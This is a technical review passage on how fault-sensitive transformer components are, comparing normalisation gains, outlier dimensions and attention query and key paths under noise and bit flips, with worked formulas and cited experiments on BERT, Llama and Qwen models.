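The formula for average damage shows how far a ranking can depend on the experimenter's definition of equal size. Suppose that a gain vector in Llama 3.1 8B and the gate projection it feeds have the same total curvature, $T=\mathrm{tr}(H)$. The projection has 14,336 times as many weights. If random noise with standard deviation $s$ hits a fraction $f$ of a component's weights, the expected rise in loss is

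$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,f\,s^2\,T$$

| Equal in both components | Expected damage from noise in the gain vector, relative to the matrix |
|---|---|
| Noise per weight, with every weight hit | 1 |
| Fraction of weights hit, with the same noise on each | 1 |
| Noise relative to the size of the weights, with every weight hit | 625 |
| Number of weights hit, with the same noise on each | 14,336 |
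| Total size of the noise ($p=2$), with every weight hit | 14,336 |

The third row assumes gains of 0.5 and matrix weights of 0.02. Noise of 1% is then 25 times larger on a gain than on a matrix weight, and damage grows with the square of the noise. In the last row, noise with a total size of 1 is 1/64 on each gain but 1/7,663 on each matrix weight. Both components have the same total curvature by assumption, so the differences between rows come entirely from the choice of comparison.

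FlipLLM flipped the same fraction of every layer, while Sun and colleagues changed the same number of weights in every component. Using a fixed fraction should make large components look fragile, while using a fixed number should do the same for small ones. Attention looked fragile under one rule and robust under the other, but normalisation was highly sensitive under both. This agreement is more convincing than either result alone, although it is unclear what FlipLLM counted as a layer.

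Even a fixed change per weight is partly arbitrary, because the same model can be written with its weights on different scales. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from attention. Multiplying all the query weights by a number $a$ and dividing all the key weights by $a$ leaves every attention score, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. If $a$ is 10, the key weights shrink to a tenth of their size, the loss becomes ten times as steep in each of them, and its curvature becomes 100 times as large. Noise of the same absolute size is then expected to do 100 times as much damage in the key projection and a hundredth as much in the query projection.

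Gains can also be scaled up if the matrix weights they feed are scaled down to compensate. If gains were ten times as large, the shift of 0.2 used by Sun and colleagues would be a fiftieth of a typical gain instead of a fifth. Their ranking therefore depends partly on the convention of initialising gains at 1.

Scaling the noise to the weights avoids this problem. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* multiplies random noise by the standard deviation of each matrix before adding it, so a matrix with weights ten times as large receives noise ten times as large. Even then, noise affects gains and matrices differently. A noisy gain changes all the weights it feeds by the same factor, as noted in *QeRL* (2025), a paper on training quantised models. Separate noise on those weights would partly cancel.

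For an engineer, the right comparison depends on where the errors come from. Perturbing the same number of weights in each component suits the case of an attacker who can flip only a few bits, and perturbations of equal relative size come closest to rounding errors. For particle hits, it is more appropriate to perturb the same fraction of each component's weights. In that case, if the gain vector and the matrix had the same total curvature, the gain vector would be no riskier than the matrix, even though each gain matters far more than each matrix weight.

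### Activations that grow with depth

Comparing blocks at different depths raises the same difficulty. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added noise to the activations of OLMo-2 1B, rather than its weights, and measured how misleading such comparisons can be. OLMo-2 1B is an open model with 16 blocks, and its developers published many checkpoints from its training.

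For each block, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier on the block's activations to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the activations and recorded the lowest noise level at which the classifier's accuracy fell below 60% (guessing would score 50%).

Late blocks seemed far more robust than early ones. After 36,000 training steps, they tolerated noise of 10.0 on average, compared with 1.4 for early blocks, a ratio of about seven. In an earlier version of the model, the ratio reached 14.7. But typical activations also grew about eightfold with depth, from 0.13 in the early blocks to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise of 0.3 is therefore more than twice a typical early activation but less than a third of a typical late one.

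Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with all activations rescaled to the same typical size, and the ratio fell to about 2. In 8 of the 37 versions of the model, robustness no longer increased steadily from early to middle to late blocks. Rescaling also removed an apparent trend over training. With raw noise, the average tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7 after the classifier's accuracy had levelled off, as if the model were becoming more fragile. With rescaling, the average tolerance changed little, from 13.8 to 15.0.

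Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the remaining factor of 2 is real. Rescaling gives every block the same overall activation size, but activations in some blocks may vary mostly along a few directions, and equal noise in all directions would still affect those blocks differently. The measurement is also coarse, because successive noise levels differed by a factor of about 3. A factor of 2 is less than one step, though averaging over blocks and repeated trials helps.

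Raw noise is still the right measure for some questions, such as how hardware faults affect a model, because an error of fixed size is larger relative to the residual stream in an early block. However, the classifier used the noisy activations from the block where the noise entered, so the experiment cannot show whether later blocks would amplify or dampen the error, which matters for the model's final output.

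Blocks can respond very differently even when noise is scaled to their activations. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests of how well a detector could tell whether a model was relying on memory or on a supplied text when noise was added at 10% of a block's own spread. The detector's score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell by 0.300 with noise in block 6 of Qwen2.5-14B but by only 0.001 in block 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The two cases differ in both model and depth, so it is unclear which caused the difference. A few extremely large coordinates would also inflate the measured spread, and noise at 10% of it could then swamp all the other coordinates.

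### Repeats on language models

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the component test on a current large language model. The closest work is *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), in which Mingze Wang, Lei Wu and colleagues measured curvature. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and a Llama-style model with 237 million, then estimated the average curvature per weight, $\mathrm{tr}(H)/k$, for each type of component. This quantity determines average damage in the formula of Sun and colleagues. Wang and colleagues injected no faults, and they estimated curvature from squared slopes of the loss, a common approximation.

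The order was the same in both models:

$$\text{embedding} \ll \text{query, key} < \text{feed-forward} < \text{value, output} \ll \text{normalisation}$$

Normalisation is again the most sensitive component, this time in language models and under random noise instead of deliberately chosen changes. The feed-forward weights are more sensitive than one half of attention and less sensitive than the other, so a single figure for attention hides the difference between its halves. This ordering appeared within the first 2% of training and lasted until the end. If it also holds in large models, whether attention looks more fragile than feed-forward weights could depend on which of the four attention matrices a study perturbs. Depth made no clear difference across the eight blocks of the Llama-style model.

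Average curvature per weight ranks components correctly when each component receives the same total amount of noise. If each weight receives the same amount instead, total curvature matters, and the order could change. The GPT-2 model has 56.6 million feed-forward weights and 19,200 normalisation gains, so its feed-forward component would have more total curvature unless its average was less than about 1/2,900 of normalisation's. There is also some doubt about the averages, because Mingze Wang and colleagues say that they calculated them on a logarithmic scale. If this means that they averaged logarithms, a few very sensitive weights would count for much less than they do in the trace.

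Their explanation for the order uses the two quantities that complicated the earlier comparisons, the number of weights and their size. When several numbers are multiplied together, the product depends most steeply on the smallest, so the slope for each factor is proportional to one over its size. From this they derive an upper limit on average curvature, which is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2}$$

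for a component with $k$ weights and total size $\lVert w\rVert_2$. Take the earlier example of 4,096 gains of 0.5 and a matrix of 58.7 million weights of 0.02. The limit for the gains is about 329,000 times the limit for the matrix. This is consistent with the measured order but doesn't prove it, because the actual curvature could be far below one limit and close to the other. The derivation also assumes a simpler feed-forward component than the gated one in Llama models.

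A training experiment gives some further evidence that the loss curves most sharply along the normalisation gains. Mingze Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, by a factor of four to ten for every component except normalisation, and the final loss fell from 2.834 to 2.784. Doubling the rate for normalisation instead raised the loss slightly above the original, to 2.837. That increase is small enough to be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

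Other work on curvature suggests that no single ranking will hold for every model and input. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that curvature patterns differ widely between the embedding, attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer, but are similar across the layers of image networks. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) varied the size of the inputs to a single attention layer. Curvature grew with roughly the fifth power of input size for query weights, but only with the square for value weights. Doubling the inputs would therefore multiply curvature by about 32 for query weights and 4 for value weights, so the query projection, which is flat in small models, may not be flat where its inputs are larger. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives upper limits on curvature for a complete block, in which the contribution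 from normalisation depends instead on how much its input varies.

Which component is more fragile can also depend on the size of the perturbation. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026), a paper on quantisation, compares attention with the feed-forward component under noise of equal relative size. The noise entered either the input of the attention output projection or the input of the feed-forward down projection, in every block at once, at levels from 0.5% to 20%. The loss rose almost in proportion to the noise at the attention projection. At the down projection it rose faster than in proportion, in all three models tested. Attention could therefore be the more fragile component under slight noise and the feed-forward component under heavy noise. The near-proportional rise also departs from the formula for average damage, which predicts a fourfold rise when small random noise doubles.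 Some of these noise levels were probably too large for an estimate based on slopes and curvature at the undamaged model.

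## Normalisation gains and outlier dimensions

Attention's place in the fragility rankings depended on how equal damage was defined, but normalisation stayed near the top. Its high rank cannot be due only to each gain feeding thousands of matrix weights, because when researchers switched off the gains of BERT, an older language model, one coordinate at a time, only a few mattered.

### One gain and the column it controls

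Let $\hat{x}$ be a token's vector after the division by its root mean square but before the gains $g$. A matrix $W$ that reads the normalised vector computes

$$W(g \odot \hat{x}) = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,\hat{x}$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ has the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $W$ by this matrix multiplies its column $i$ by $g_i$. If a fault changes $g_i$ by $\delta$, the output therefore changes by

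$$\delta\,\hat{x}_i\,W_{\cdot i}$$

where $W_{\cdot i}$ is column $i$. The length of the column depends on which matrices read the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B the numbers are:

| Normalisation | What reads its output | Weights per gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | Query, key and value projections | 6,144 |
| Before feed-forward | Gate and up projections | 28,672 |
| After the last block | Output matrix | 128,256 |

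If the weights in a column are similar in size, a 10% error in the gain that scales the column changes the output more than a 10% error in one of its weights. The change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is about 78 times as large for a gain before attention and about 169 times as large for a gain before the feed-forward component. Both errors affect every token.

In absolute terms, the effect of one gain is still small. If all 4,096 coordinates of $\hat{x}$ are similar in size and have similar gains, setting one gain to zero changes the vector by 1/64 of its length, or about 1.6%. A single wrong gain can do serious damage only if $\delta$ is enormous, as after an exponent flip, or if $\hat{x}_i$ is far larger than the other coordinates.

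### Forty-eight parameters in BERT

Some coordinates are that large, and *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a model can depend on them. BERT is a Google model from 2018 that fills in masked words in a text. The base version has 110 million weights, 12 blocks and a width of 768. It uses LayerNorm, which multiplies each coordinate by the gain and then adds a learned offset. BERT normalises the residual stream itself after each addition, so every block ends with a normalisation.

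Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both the gain and the offset of this last normalisation lay at least three standard deviations from the block's average, in at least half of the blocks. In BERT-base, they settled on two coordinates, numbers 308 and 381. They set the gain and offset to zero at both positions in all 12 blocks, which changed 48 parameters, and measured the loss on masked words from Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen coordinates 1,000 times. They also tested five related models:

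| Model | Parameters set to zero | Loss, intact | Loss without outlier coordinates | Loss without random coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |

BERT-base's perplexity on the masked words rose from about 10 to about 93, and RoBERTa's rose from about 7 to about 2,600. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the damaged RoBERTa replaced the missing word "action" with "dinner", giving a blend of "comedy, dinner, and horror".

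Kovaleva and colleagues had to loosen their selection rule for BERT-large and RoBERTa, but the finding does not depend on that rule. They also switched off every coordinate one at a time, and in each model, removing a few of them did far more damage than removing any of the others.

They then tested BERT-base on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning (extra training) on each task. Removing the two coordinates lowered its score by 44.1 points from 88.8 on a sentence-similarity task, and by 27.9 points from 84.1 on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Removing random pairs of coordinates changed no score by more than 1.1 points on average. When they zeroed the outlier parameters before fine-tuning, the model lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so fine-tuning can mostly make up for the loss.

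Parameter size explains part of the effect. Zeroing the 12 largest offsets anywhere in the model, along with their gains, raised the loss to 3.21, almost as much as the 3.32 from removing coordinate 308. Zeroing twice as many raised it to 3.42, compared with 4.53 for removing both outlier coordinates. Zeroing the 24 largest gains and their offsets raised the loss only to 2.74. Removing the same coordinate in block after block therefore does more harm than removing the largest parameters wherever they are.

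The experiment gives limited evidence about faults in gains because it sets both a coordinate's gain and its offset to zero, which removes the coordinate from the stream at the end of every block. The result therefore shows how much BERT depends on the coordinate rather than how it responds to a slightly wrong gain. In preliminary tests, zeroing the same positions in the embeddings and in the linear layers made no significant difference, possibly because the rest of the stream and LayerNorm's own offset still gave the coordinate a value.

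The experiment also did not test gains in a model built like current ones. Because GPT-2 normalises before each component, as current models do, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed its feed-forward output weights instead of its gains. Removing one coordinate this way raised the loss of the 770-million-weight version only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the BERT result and looked for a cause. In BERT and RoBERTa, the values in outlier dimensions correlated with how often each token had appeared in the training text. The same dimensions helped attention focus on special tokens, such as the separator between sentences. These dimensions may represent token frequency, but that would not explain why a model stores it in such large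 values.

### A wrong gain, a huge value and a small vector

A fault near a normalisation can do harm in several ways, which are easy to confuse because each can ruin the model. The table distinguishes them using a vector with four coordinates. All gains are 1 unless stated, and the small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator is left out.

| Case | Vector before normalisation | Vector after gain |
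|---|---|---|
| Intact | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Gain of 1,000 on the first coordinate | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1000, −1, 1, −1) |
| First coordinate wrong | (1000, −1, 1, −1) | (2, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002) |
| Small vector, intact | (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Small vector, first coordinate wrong by 0.01 | (0.02, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01) | (1.51, −0.76, 0.76, −0.76) |

The wrong gain acts after the division, so it changes only one of the four coordinates. The damage comes from the column of weights that multiplies this oversized coordinate.

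An error in the input vector, unlike an error in a gain, affects every coordinate of the output because all the coordinates share a divisor. If one value in a vector of four ones becomes 1000, the divisor rises from 1 to $\sqrt{(1000^2+3)/4}$, or about 500. The faulty coordinate comes out at about 2, which looks harmless, while the three correct ones shrink to about 1/500 of their proper size. This can happen even when the gains are correct, and the faulty value can come from any component that writes to the residual stream.

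For a small vector, the division magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 moves the first coordinate by 0.51, but the same error in the larger vector would move it by only about 0.0075. According to *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), a small change in any input can grow by at most the largest gain divided by the input's root mean square, with $\epsilon$ included. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual $\epsilon$ as $10^{-5}$, so with gains of 1 the magnification cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}}$, or about 316. The same paper also reports trying $10^{-12}$, which would raise the limit to a million.

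In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) link this magnification to fragile weights. Their main example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any one bit changes the answer. They prove that, as strings get longer, a transformer can compute parity only if its weights or the magnification in its normalisations grow. On long enough strings, even a tiny random change to such a model's weights changes its output substantially on average. The proof shows that this magnification can give a model new abilities while making it less robust. It does not show how fragile an ordinary language model is, because transformers rarely learn parity in practice.

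Normalisation can also remove errors. If a fault multiplies the whole vector by the same number, the division cancels it. In an experiment from *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026), halving all the weights in one mid-depth layer left the next block's normalised activations pointing in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 (1 means identical). Adding a large constant to the weights lowered the similarity to between 0.81 and 0.88. The residual stream also helped preserve the direction, because it still carried the intact contributions of all the earlier blocks.

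### Outlier dimensions in RMSNorm models

Most open-weight language models since 2023 use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, as *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) notes, but they still have outlier dimensions, which are fixed coordinates with persistently large values. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found them in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. Some of these models also have massive activations, which are far larger but occur in only a few tokens, often just the first. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the first token has values above 1,000 in coordinates 1806 and 1423, and coordinate 1423 is also large for most other tokens. GPT-OSS has outlier dimensions but no massive activations, so the two probably need separate explanations.

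For outlier dimensions, Qiu and colleagues propose that models use the shared divisor as a volume control. Making one coordinate larger turns all the others down. If the outlier accounts for a fraction $r$ of the vector's length, and its gain is $\eta$ times the largest gain, they prove that

$$\lVert\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\rVert_{\mathrm{rms}} \le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\eta^2 r^2}$$

The left side is the root mean square of the result. With a largest gain of 1 and a very small $\eta$, the limit is 0.44 when $r$ is 0.9 and 0.14 when $r$ is 0.99.

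This only works if the gain on the outlier is small, since otherwise the outlier would dominate the result. In a model with 24.6 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues found that most gains were close to 1, but the gain on the outlier dimension, number 304, fell as low as 0.004.

Their training experiments, on models with 2 billion weights, support the idea. An ordinary model reached a loss of 1.964 and had activations up to 6,000. Replacing normalisation with a function that treats each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation to 73 but raised the loss to 2.216. The replacement also changed other things, including the learning rate at which training was stable. The stronger evidence is that adding learned gates, which can turn coordinates down directly, brought the loss back to 1.969 without restoring the very large activations.

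Capping activations at 100 made training fail in the ordinary model. In a model with gated attention, which already had fewer massive activations, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Training thus seems to need some way to rescale activations, but not necessarily through outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, likewise conclude that changing a model's design can suppress massive activations without making it worse at predicting text.

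For a trained RMSNorm model, this reverses the lesson from BERT. Setting a gain of 0.004 to zero should do almost nothing, because the gain already removes nearly all of that coordinate, but raising it could do a lot of harm. Suppose a vector has 2,048 coordinates and the outlier's magnitude is 90% of the vector's length. After the division, the outlier is about 41 and the other coordinates are typically about 0.44. The gain then cuts the outlier to 0.16. If a fault changed the gain to 1, the following matrices would receive a value about 93 times as large as a typical one.

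A top-bit flip would cause such an error even in eight-bit storage. If the largest gain in the vector is 1, the flip changes 0.004 to about −1. A search that ranks weights by size would probably miss such a small gain. RIFT might still find it through the gradient half of its score, because the gain's gradient is proportional to the large value it multiplies.

Some models have gains far from 1. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that gains generally grow with depth and often reach about 100 in models with standard attention, compared with about 2 in models with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. Adding a fixed error of 0.2, as in the component test on the translation model, would hardly change a gain of 100 but would multiply a gain of 0.004 by 51. Flipping the top exponent bit in BF16 would shrink the gain of 100 to almost zero and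 make the gain of 0.004 extremely large.

Massive activations show how the shared divisor affects undamaged models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the second block's feed-forward component adds the huge values to the residual stream, and the 31st block's cancels them by adding values of opposite sign. Between those blocks, normalisation shrinks all but a few coordinates of the affected tokens to nearly zero, so their normalised vectors are nearly the same whatever the text. A fault that put a huge value into an ordinary token's residual stream would erase its content in much the same way, but no later block would add a matching value to cancel it.

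Gains also help create massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that in Qwen3-4B the gains before one early feed-forward component amplify the first token much more than the others, and that certain feed-forward weights then turn it into a massive activation.

They also ran what may be the closest thing to a BERT Busters test on an RMSNorm model, although they masked activations rather than the gains. From that early block onwards, they zeroed the coordinates with the largest gains in the input to attention, for the first token only. Masking 70% of the coordinates barely changed a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's MMLU score, which was 54.2% compared with 53.8% without masking. Masking all of them cut it to 27.7%. Masking the coordinates with the largest activations, or random ones, also did substantial harm. This fits with Qiu and colleagues'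 finding that the important outliers have small gains, but it provides little evidence about ordinary tokens.

### Normalisation before, after or around a component

How far an error spreads depends on where the model normalises. If $F$ is an attention or feed-forward component, the three common arrangements are:

| Placement | Update of the stream | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| After | $x' = \mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x))$ | BERT |
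| Before | $x' = x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ | GPT-2, Llama |
| Around | $x' = x + \mathrm{Norm}_{\text{out}}(F(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{in}}(x)))$ | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, analysed how large the residual stream can become under the last two arrangements. With normalisation only before each component, nothing restricts what a component adds to the stream. Kan and colleagues prove that, in theory, training then has optimal solutions of unlimited size. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, prevents this, but their limit on the average size of the final activations still grows exponentially with the number of blocks $D$:

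$$\text{before: } (1+C)^D\,s_0 \qquad\qquad \text{around: } s_0 + 2D\,(g_{\max}+b_{\max})$$

Here $s_0$ is the root mean square of the embedded text, $C$ depends on the strength of the weight decay, and $g_{\max}$ and $b_{\max}$ are the largest gain and offset in the output normalisations. For 32 blocks, the first limit is 21 times $s_0$ if $C$ is 0.1 and over four billion times $s_0$ if $C$ is 1. The second limit adds at most 64 to $s_0$ if the gains are no larger than 1 and there are no offsets. These are upper limits, so they do not show that activations grow exponentially in any particular model. In their experiments, Kan and colleagues did find that activations were more regular with normalisation on both sides.

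They studied training and did not inject faults, but the formulas suggest how faults would spread. Suppose a damaged feed-forward weight produces a value of one million in a model 4,096 numbers wide. With normalisation only before the component, the full million enters the residual stream, and every later normalisation shrinks the correct coordinates to almost nothing. With an output normalisation and gains of 1, the value entering the stream is at most 64. If the other coordinates of the stream are about 1, the next normalisation shrinks them by only about 30%, so most of the stream survives even though the component's contribution is lost.

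The output gains don't have this protection because they act after the division, so an error in one goes directly into the residual stream. Placing normalisation around a component may therefore make its matrices less sensitive to errors while adding a new set of sensitive gains.

In BERT, normalisation divides the stream itself. A huge value therefore shrinks the correct coordinates permanently, because the next block starts from the shrunken vector. In Llama, the correct values remain in the stream at full size, so they would become usable again if a later block happened to cancel the huge value.

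### Folding the gains into the matrices

An engineer could remove every normalisation gain from Llama 3.1 8B without changing what the model computes, apart from rounding. In Llama models, a matrix always reads the normalised vector directly. It is therefore enough to multiply each column of that matrix by its gain once, store the result and skip the gains from then on:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$$

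Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* to show that the gains do not expand what such a model can compute. Sun, Canziani and colleagues omit gains from their equations for the same reason.

After folding, no single stored number scales a whole column. To reproduce a 10% error in one gain, a fault would have to change every weight in the column by 10%. Software also no longer keeps gains in floating point alongside eight-bit matrices. The extreme sensitivity of each gain therefore depends partly on how the model is stored, and two files that define the same function can differ in how easily one flipped bit ruins them.

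The experiments still apply to these models as people normally distribute and run them, with separate gains. Gains are also useful during training. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with and without them, the final loss was 0.028 higher without gains, or 0.015 higher after tuning the learning rate for the model without gains. They attribute the benefit to faster learning, an explanation that doesn't require the gains to stay separate after training.

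Training choices also affect the sensitivity of gains. In a simplified linear model, Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove that weight decay on the gains keeps both the gains and the curvature of the loss bounded, when they can otherwise grow without limit. The published code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs on this setting.

Folding a gain into the next matrix does not remove the division, so a huge value in the residual stream still shrinks every other coordinate. Some gains cannot be folded. In BERT, the normalised vector goes to the next matrices and also continues along the residual stream, so rescaling the matrices would not correct the stream. The parameters that Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed were of this kind, and their importance does not come from the storage format. The gains in Gemma 3's output normalisations cannot be folded either, because an addition follows them instead of a matrix.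 Gemma 3 and Qwen3 also normalise queries and keys just before comparing them, and no matrix follows those gains.

Folding the gains into the weight matrices can make those matrices more fragile in eight-bit storage. If one gain is ten times as large as the rest, folding makes its column ten times as large relative to the others. The matrix's step size can then increase by up to ten times, and the error from any top-bit flip increases with it. Using a separate step size for each column would avoid this.

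Repeating a fault search on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with the normalisation gains folded into the adjacent weights would show how much of normalisation's 41.2% share of critical faults in RIFT comes from storing the gains separately. If ruining the folded model took many more bit flips, separate storage would account for much of the danger. If it still took only about five, the model would have enough other weak points that removing the gains hardly helps. None of the fault searches appears to have made this comparison.

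## Errors in the query and key path of attention

Attention accounts for 47.3% of the critical faults in RIFT. This share cannot be explained in the same way as the effect of normalisation gains, because no attention weight scales a whole column of a later matrix as a gain does. One possible explanation is that a small query or key error could, through the softmax, redirect attention from one token to another. The clearest experimental support comes from a study of faults during training, but those faults were in computed values, which exist for a single calculation, rather than in stored weights.

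### Query and key faults during training

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the output of one part of one block at a time while small language models trained. Their main model was SmolLM2-135M, with 135 million weights, and the faulty runs covered steps 1,222 to 2,035. In 1% of those steps, or about eight, they picked 100,000 numbers at random from the chosen output in block 20 and flipped four random bits in each. They did not alter the weights directly. A corrupted query lasted for one step, but the training update calculated from it changed the weights permanently.

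Each faulty run was compared with a fault-free run by the largest rise in loss at any step and the difference in loss at the end. Training is not perfectly repeatable, so the fault-free run was also repeated to measure how much the loss varies without faults. Between any two fault-free runs, the loss differed by at most 0.0093 at any one step and at most 0.000456 at the end.

Faults in queries and keys changed the loss modestly at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Faults in the outputs of the block's two normalisations also left lasting differences. Faults in the values, the feed-forward component and the block's final output raised the loss much more at first, but this effect faded as training continued. A second model, NanoChat-GPT-124M, gave the same ranking with faults in block 5.

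The query and key result also held in SmolLM2-135M when Xia and colleagues moved the faults to block 10, cut the fault rate to 0.1% (about one faulty step per run) or corrupted 1% of each output instead of a fixed number of elements. Corrupting a fixed number of elements can make small outputs look more fragile than they are.

The lasting differences may still be slight. Xia and colleagues plot them as multiples of the fault-free variation, which is only 0.000456. A final difference ten times that size would raise perplexity by less than half a percent.

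Their explanation is that a query or key fault changes the weight updates without causing a visible jump in the loss. This fits the normalisation before attention, whose output feeds the queries and keys, better than the other normalisation, which feeds only the feed-forward component. Gradient clipping, which shrinks an update when the gradients are unusually large, may also help explain why the more dramatic faults fade. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that when a fault makes the gradients infinite, clipping sets them all to zero, so the model in effect skips one batch of text.

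Query and key faults also account for little of the overall risk in training. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Xia and colleagues spread 813 faults over both passes in Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, with ten corrupted numbers per fault. The final loss rose by 0.0172 and 0.0230 respectively. Computing the query and key path twice and repeating the step when the results differed reduced these rises only to 0.0169 and 0.0215. Protecting only the backward pass reduced them to 0.0003 and 0.0011. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault, unprotected training diverged, and only a combination of protections kept the loss close to normal.

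A deployed model's weights are not updated, so a brief fault cannot leave a lasting error in them. The immediate rise in loss is therefore the better guide to the fault's severity, and by that measure query and key faults were among the milder ones. A wrong stored weight, however, produces wrong values every time the model runs.

### How a wrong score changes a head's output

Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be one token's scores and $A_1, A_2, \dots$ the attention weights that the softmax makes from them. If one score changes slightly, the attention weights change at the rate

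$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial s_j} = A_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - A_j)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. With only two tokens, the size of this rate is $A_1A_2$. It peaks at 0.25 when the two tokens tie, and it is close to zero when one of them takes nearly all the attention.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two tokens | 2.0 and 1.9 | 9.9 and 1.9 |
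| Attention weight on the first token | 0.525 | 0.9997 |
| Rate of change with the score | 0.249 | 0.0003 |
| Attention weight after adding 0.5 to the second score | 0.401 | 0.9994 |
| Attention weight after adding 20 to the second score | almost 0 | almost 0 |

An error of 0.5 gives the second token more weight than the first in the narrow case but has almost no effect in the wide case. An error of 20 reverses the order in both cases, so a wide margin protects only against errors smaller than the margin.

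The head's output is the average $o = \sum_i A_i v_i$ of the tokens' values, and it changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j - o)$$

A small score error therefore barely changes the head's output if the two tokens have similar value vectors, even when their scores tie. It also has little effect if the head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, because each $A_j$ is then only 0.001. The head is most fragile when it splits its attention almost evenly between a few tokens whose value vectors differ widely.

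### The limit on query and key errors

However wrong a query or key is, the softmax still produces attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The head's output is therefore still a weighted average of the values, so an error cannot move it further than the distance between the two values furthest apart. In the two-token example, if the values are 1 and −1, the output stays between −1 and 1 whatever the scores are.

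Errors in values have no such limit. An error of 1,000 in the second token's value shifts the output by 475 when the margin is narrow and by about 0.3 when it is wide. An error in the output projection's result enters the residual stream at full size, because no attention weight multiplies it.

Unlike a single faulty value, a faulty weight in the value projection changes the values of all tokens. The attention weights add up to 1, so averaging these values reduces the error only to the extent that the errors in different tokens cancel.

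The limit on query and key errors no longer holds if the arithmetic overflows, because an infinite score normally makes the softmax return NaN. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit in a small Llama-style model's matrix multiplications, almost all of the multiplications produced NaN.

Most experiments on computed values support the idea that the softmax limits the effect of errors in attention scores, unless the errors cause overflow. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) flipped a high bit in the results of matrix multiplications while two trained models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, processed text. The attention output projection and the last feed-forward matrix (the down projection in Llama) were far more sensitive than the other parts. Xie and colleagues point out that a normalisation follows both, so one huge value distorts a whole vector. Errors in the attention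 scores stay confined because they go through a softmax.

Number formats probably exaggerated the contrast between keys and the output projection. The software rounded keys back to eight-bit integers, which capped their errors, but left the output projection's results in floating point. OPT-1.3B tolerated a few large errors or many small ones in its keys, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did severe damage.

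Altenbernd and colleagues produced much larger score errors by flipping exponent bits in the multiplication that appeared to compute the attention scores, in a model with 60 million weights. Some scores reached $3 \times 10^{20}$, yet almost all the measurable effects on the final loss came from faults in the backward pass. This does not necessarily contradict *TrainSDC*, because a small lasting effect could have gone unnoticed. The final loss in Altenbernd and colleagues' fault-free runs varied by about 0.006 with the random starting weights, 13 times the variation that Xia and colleagues allowed for.

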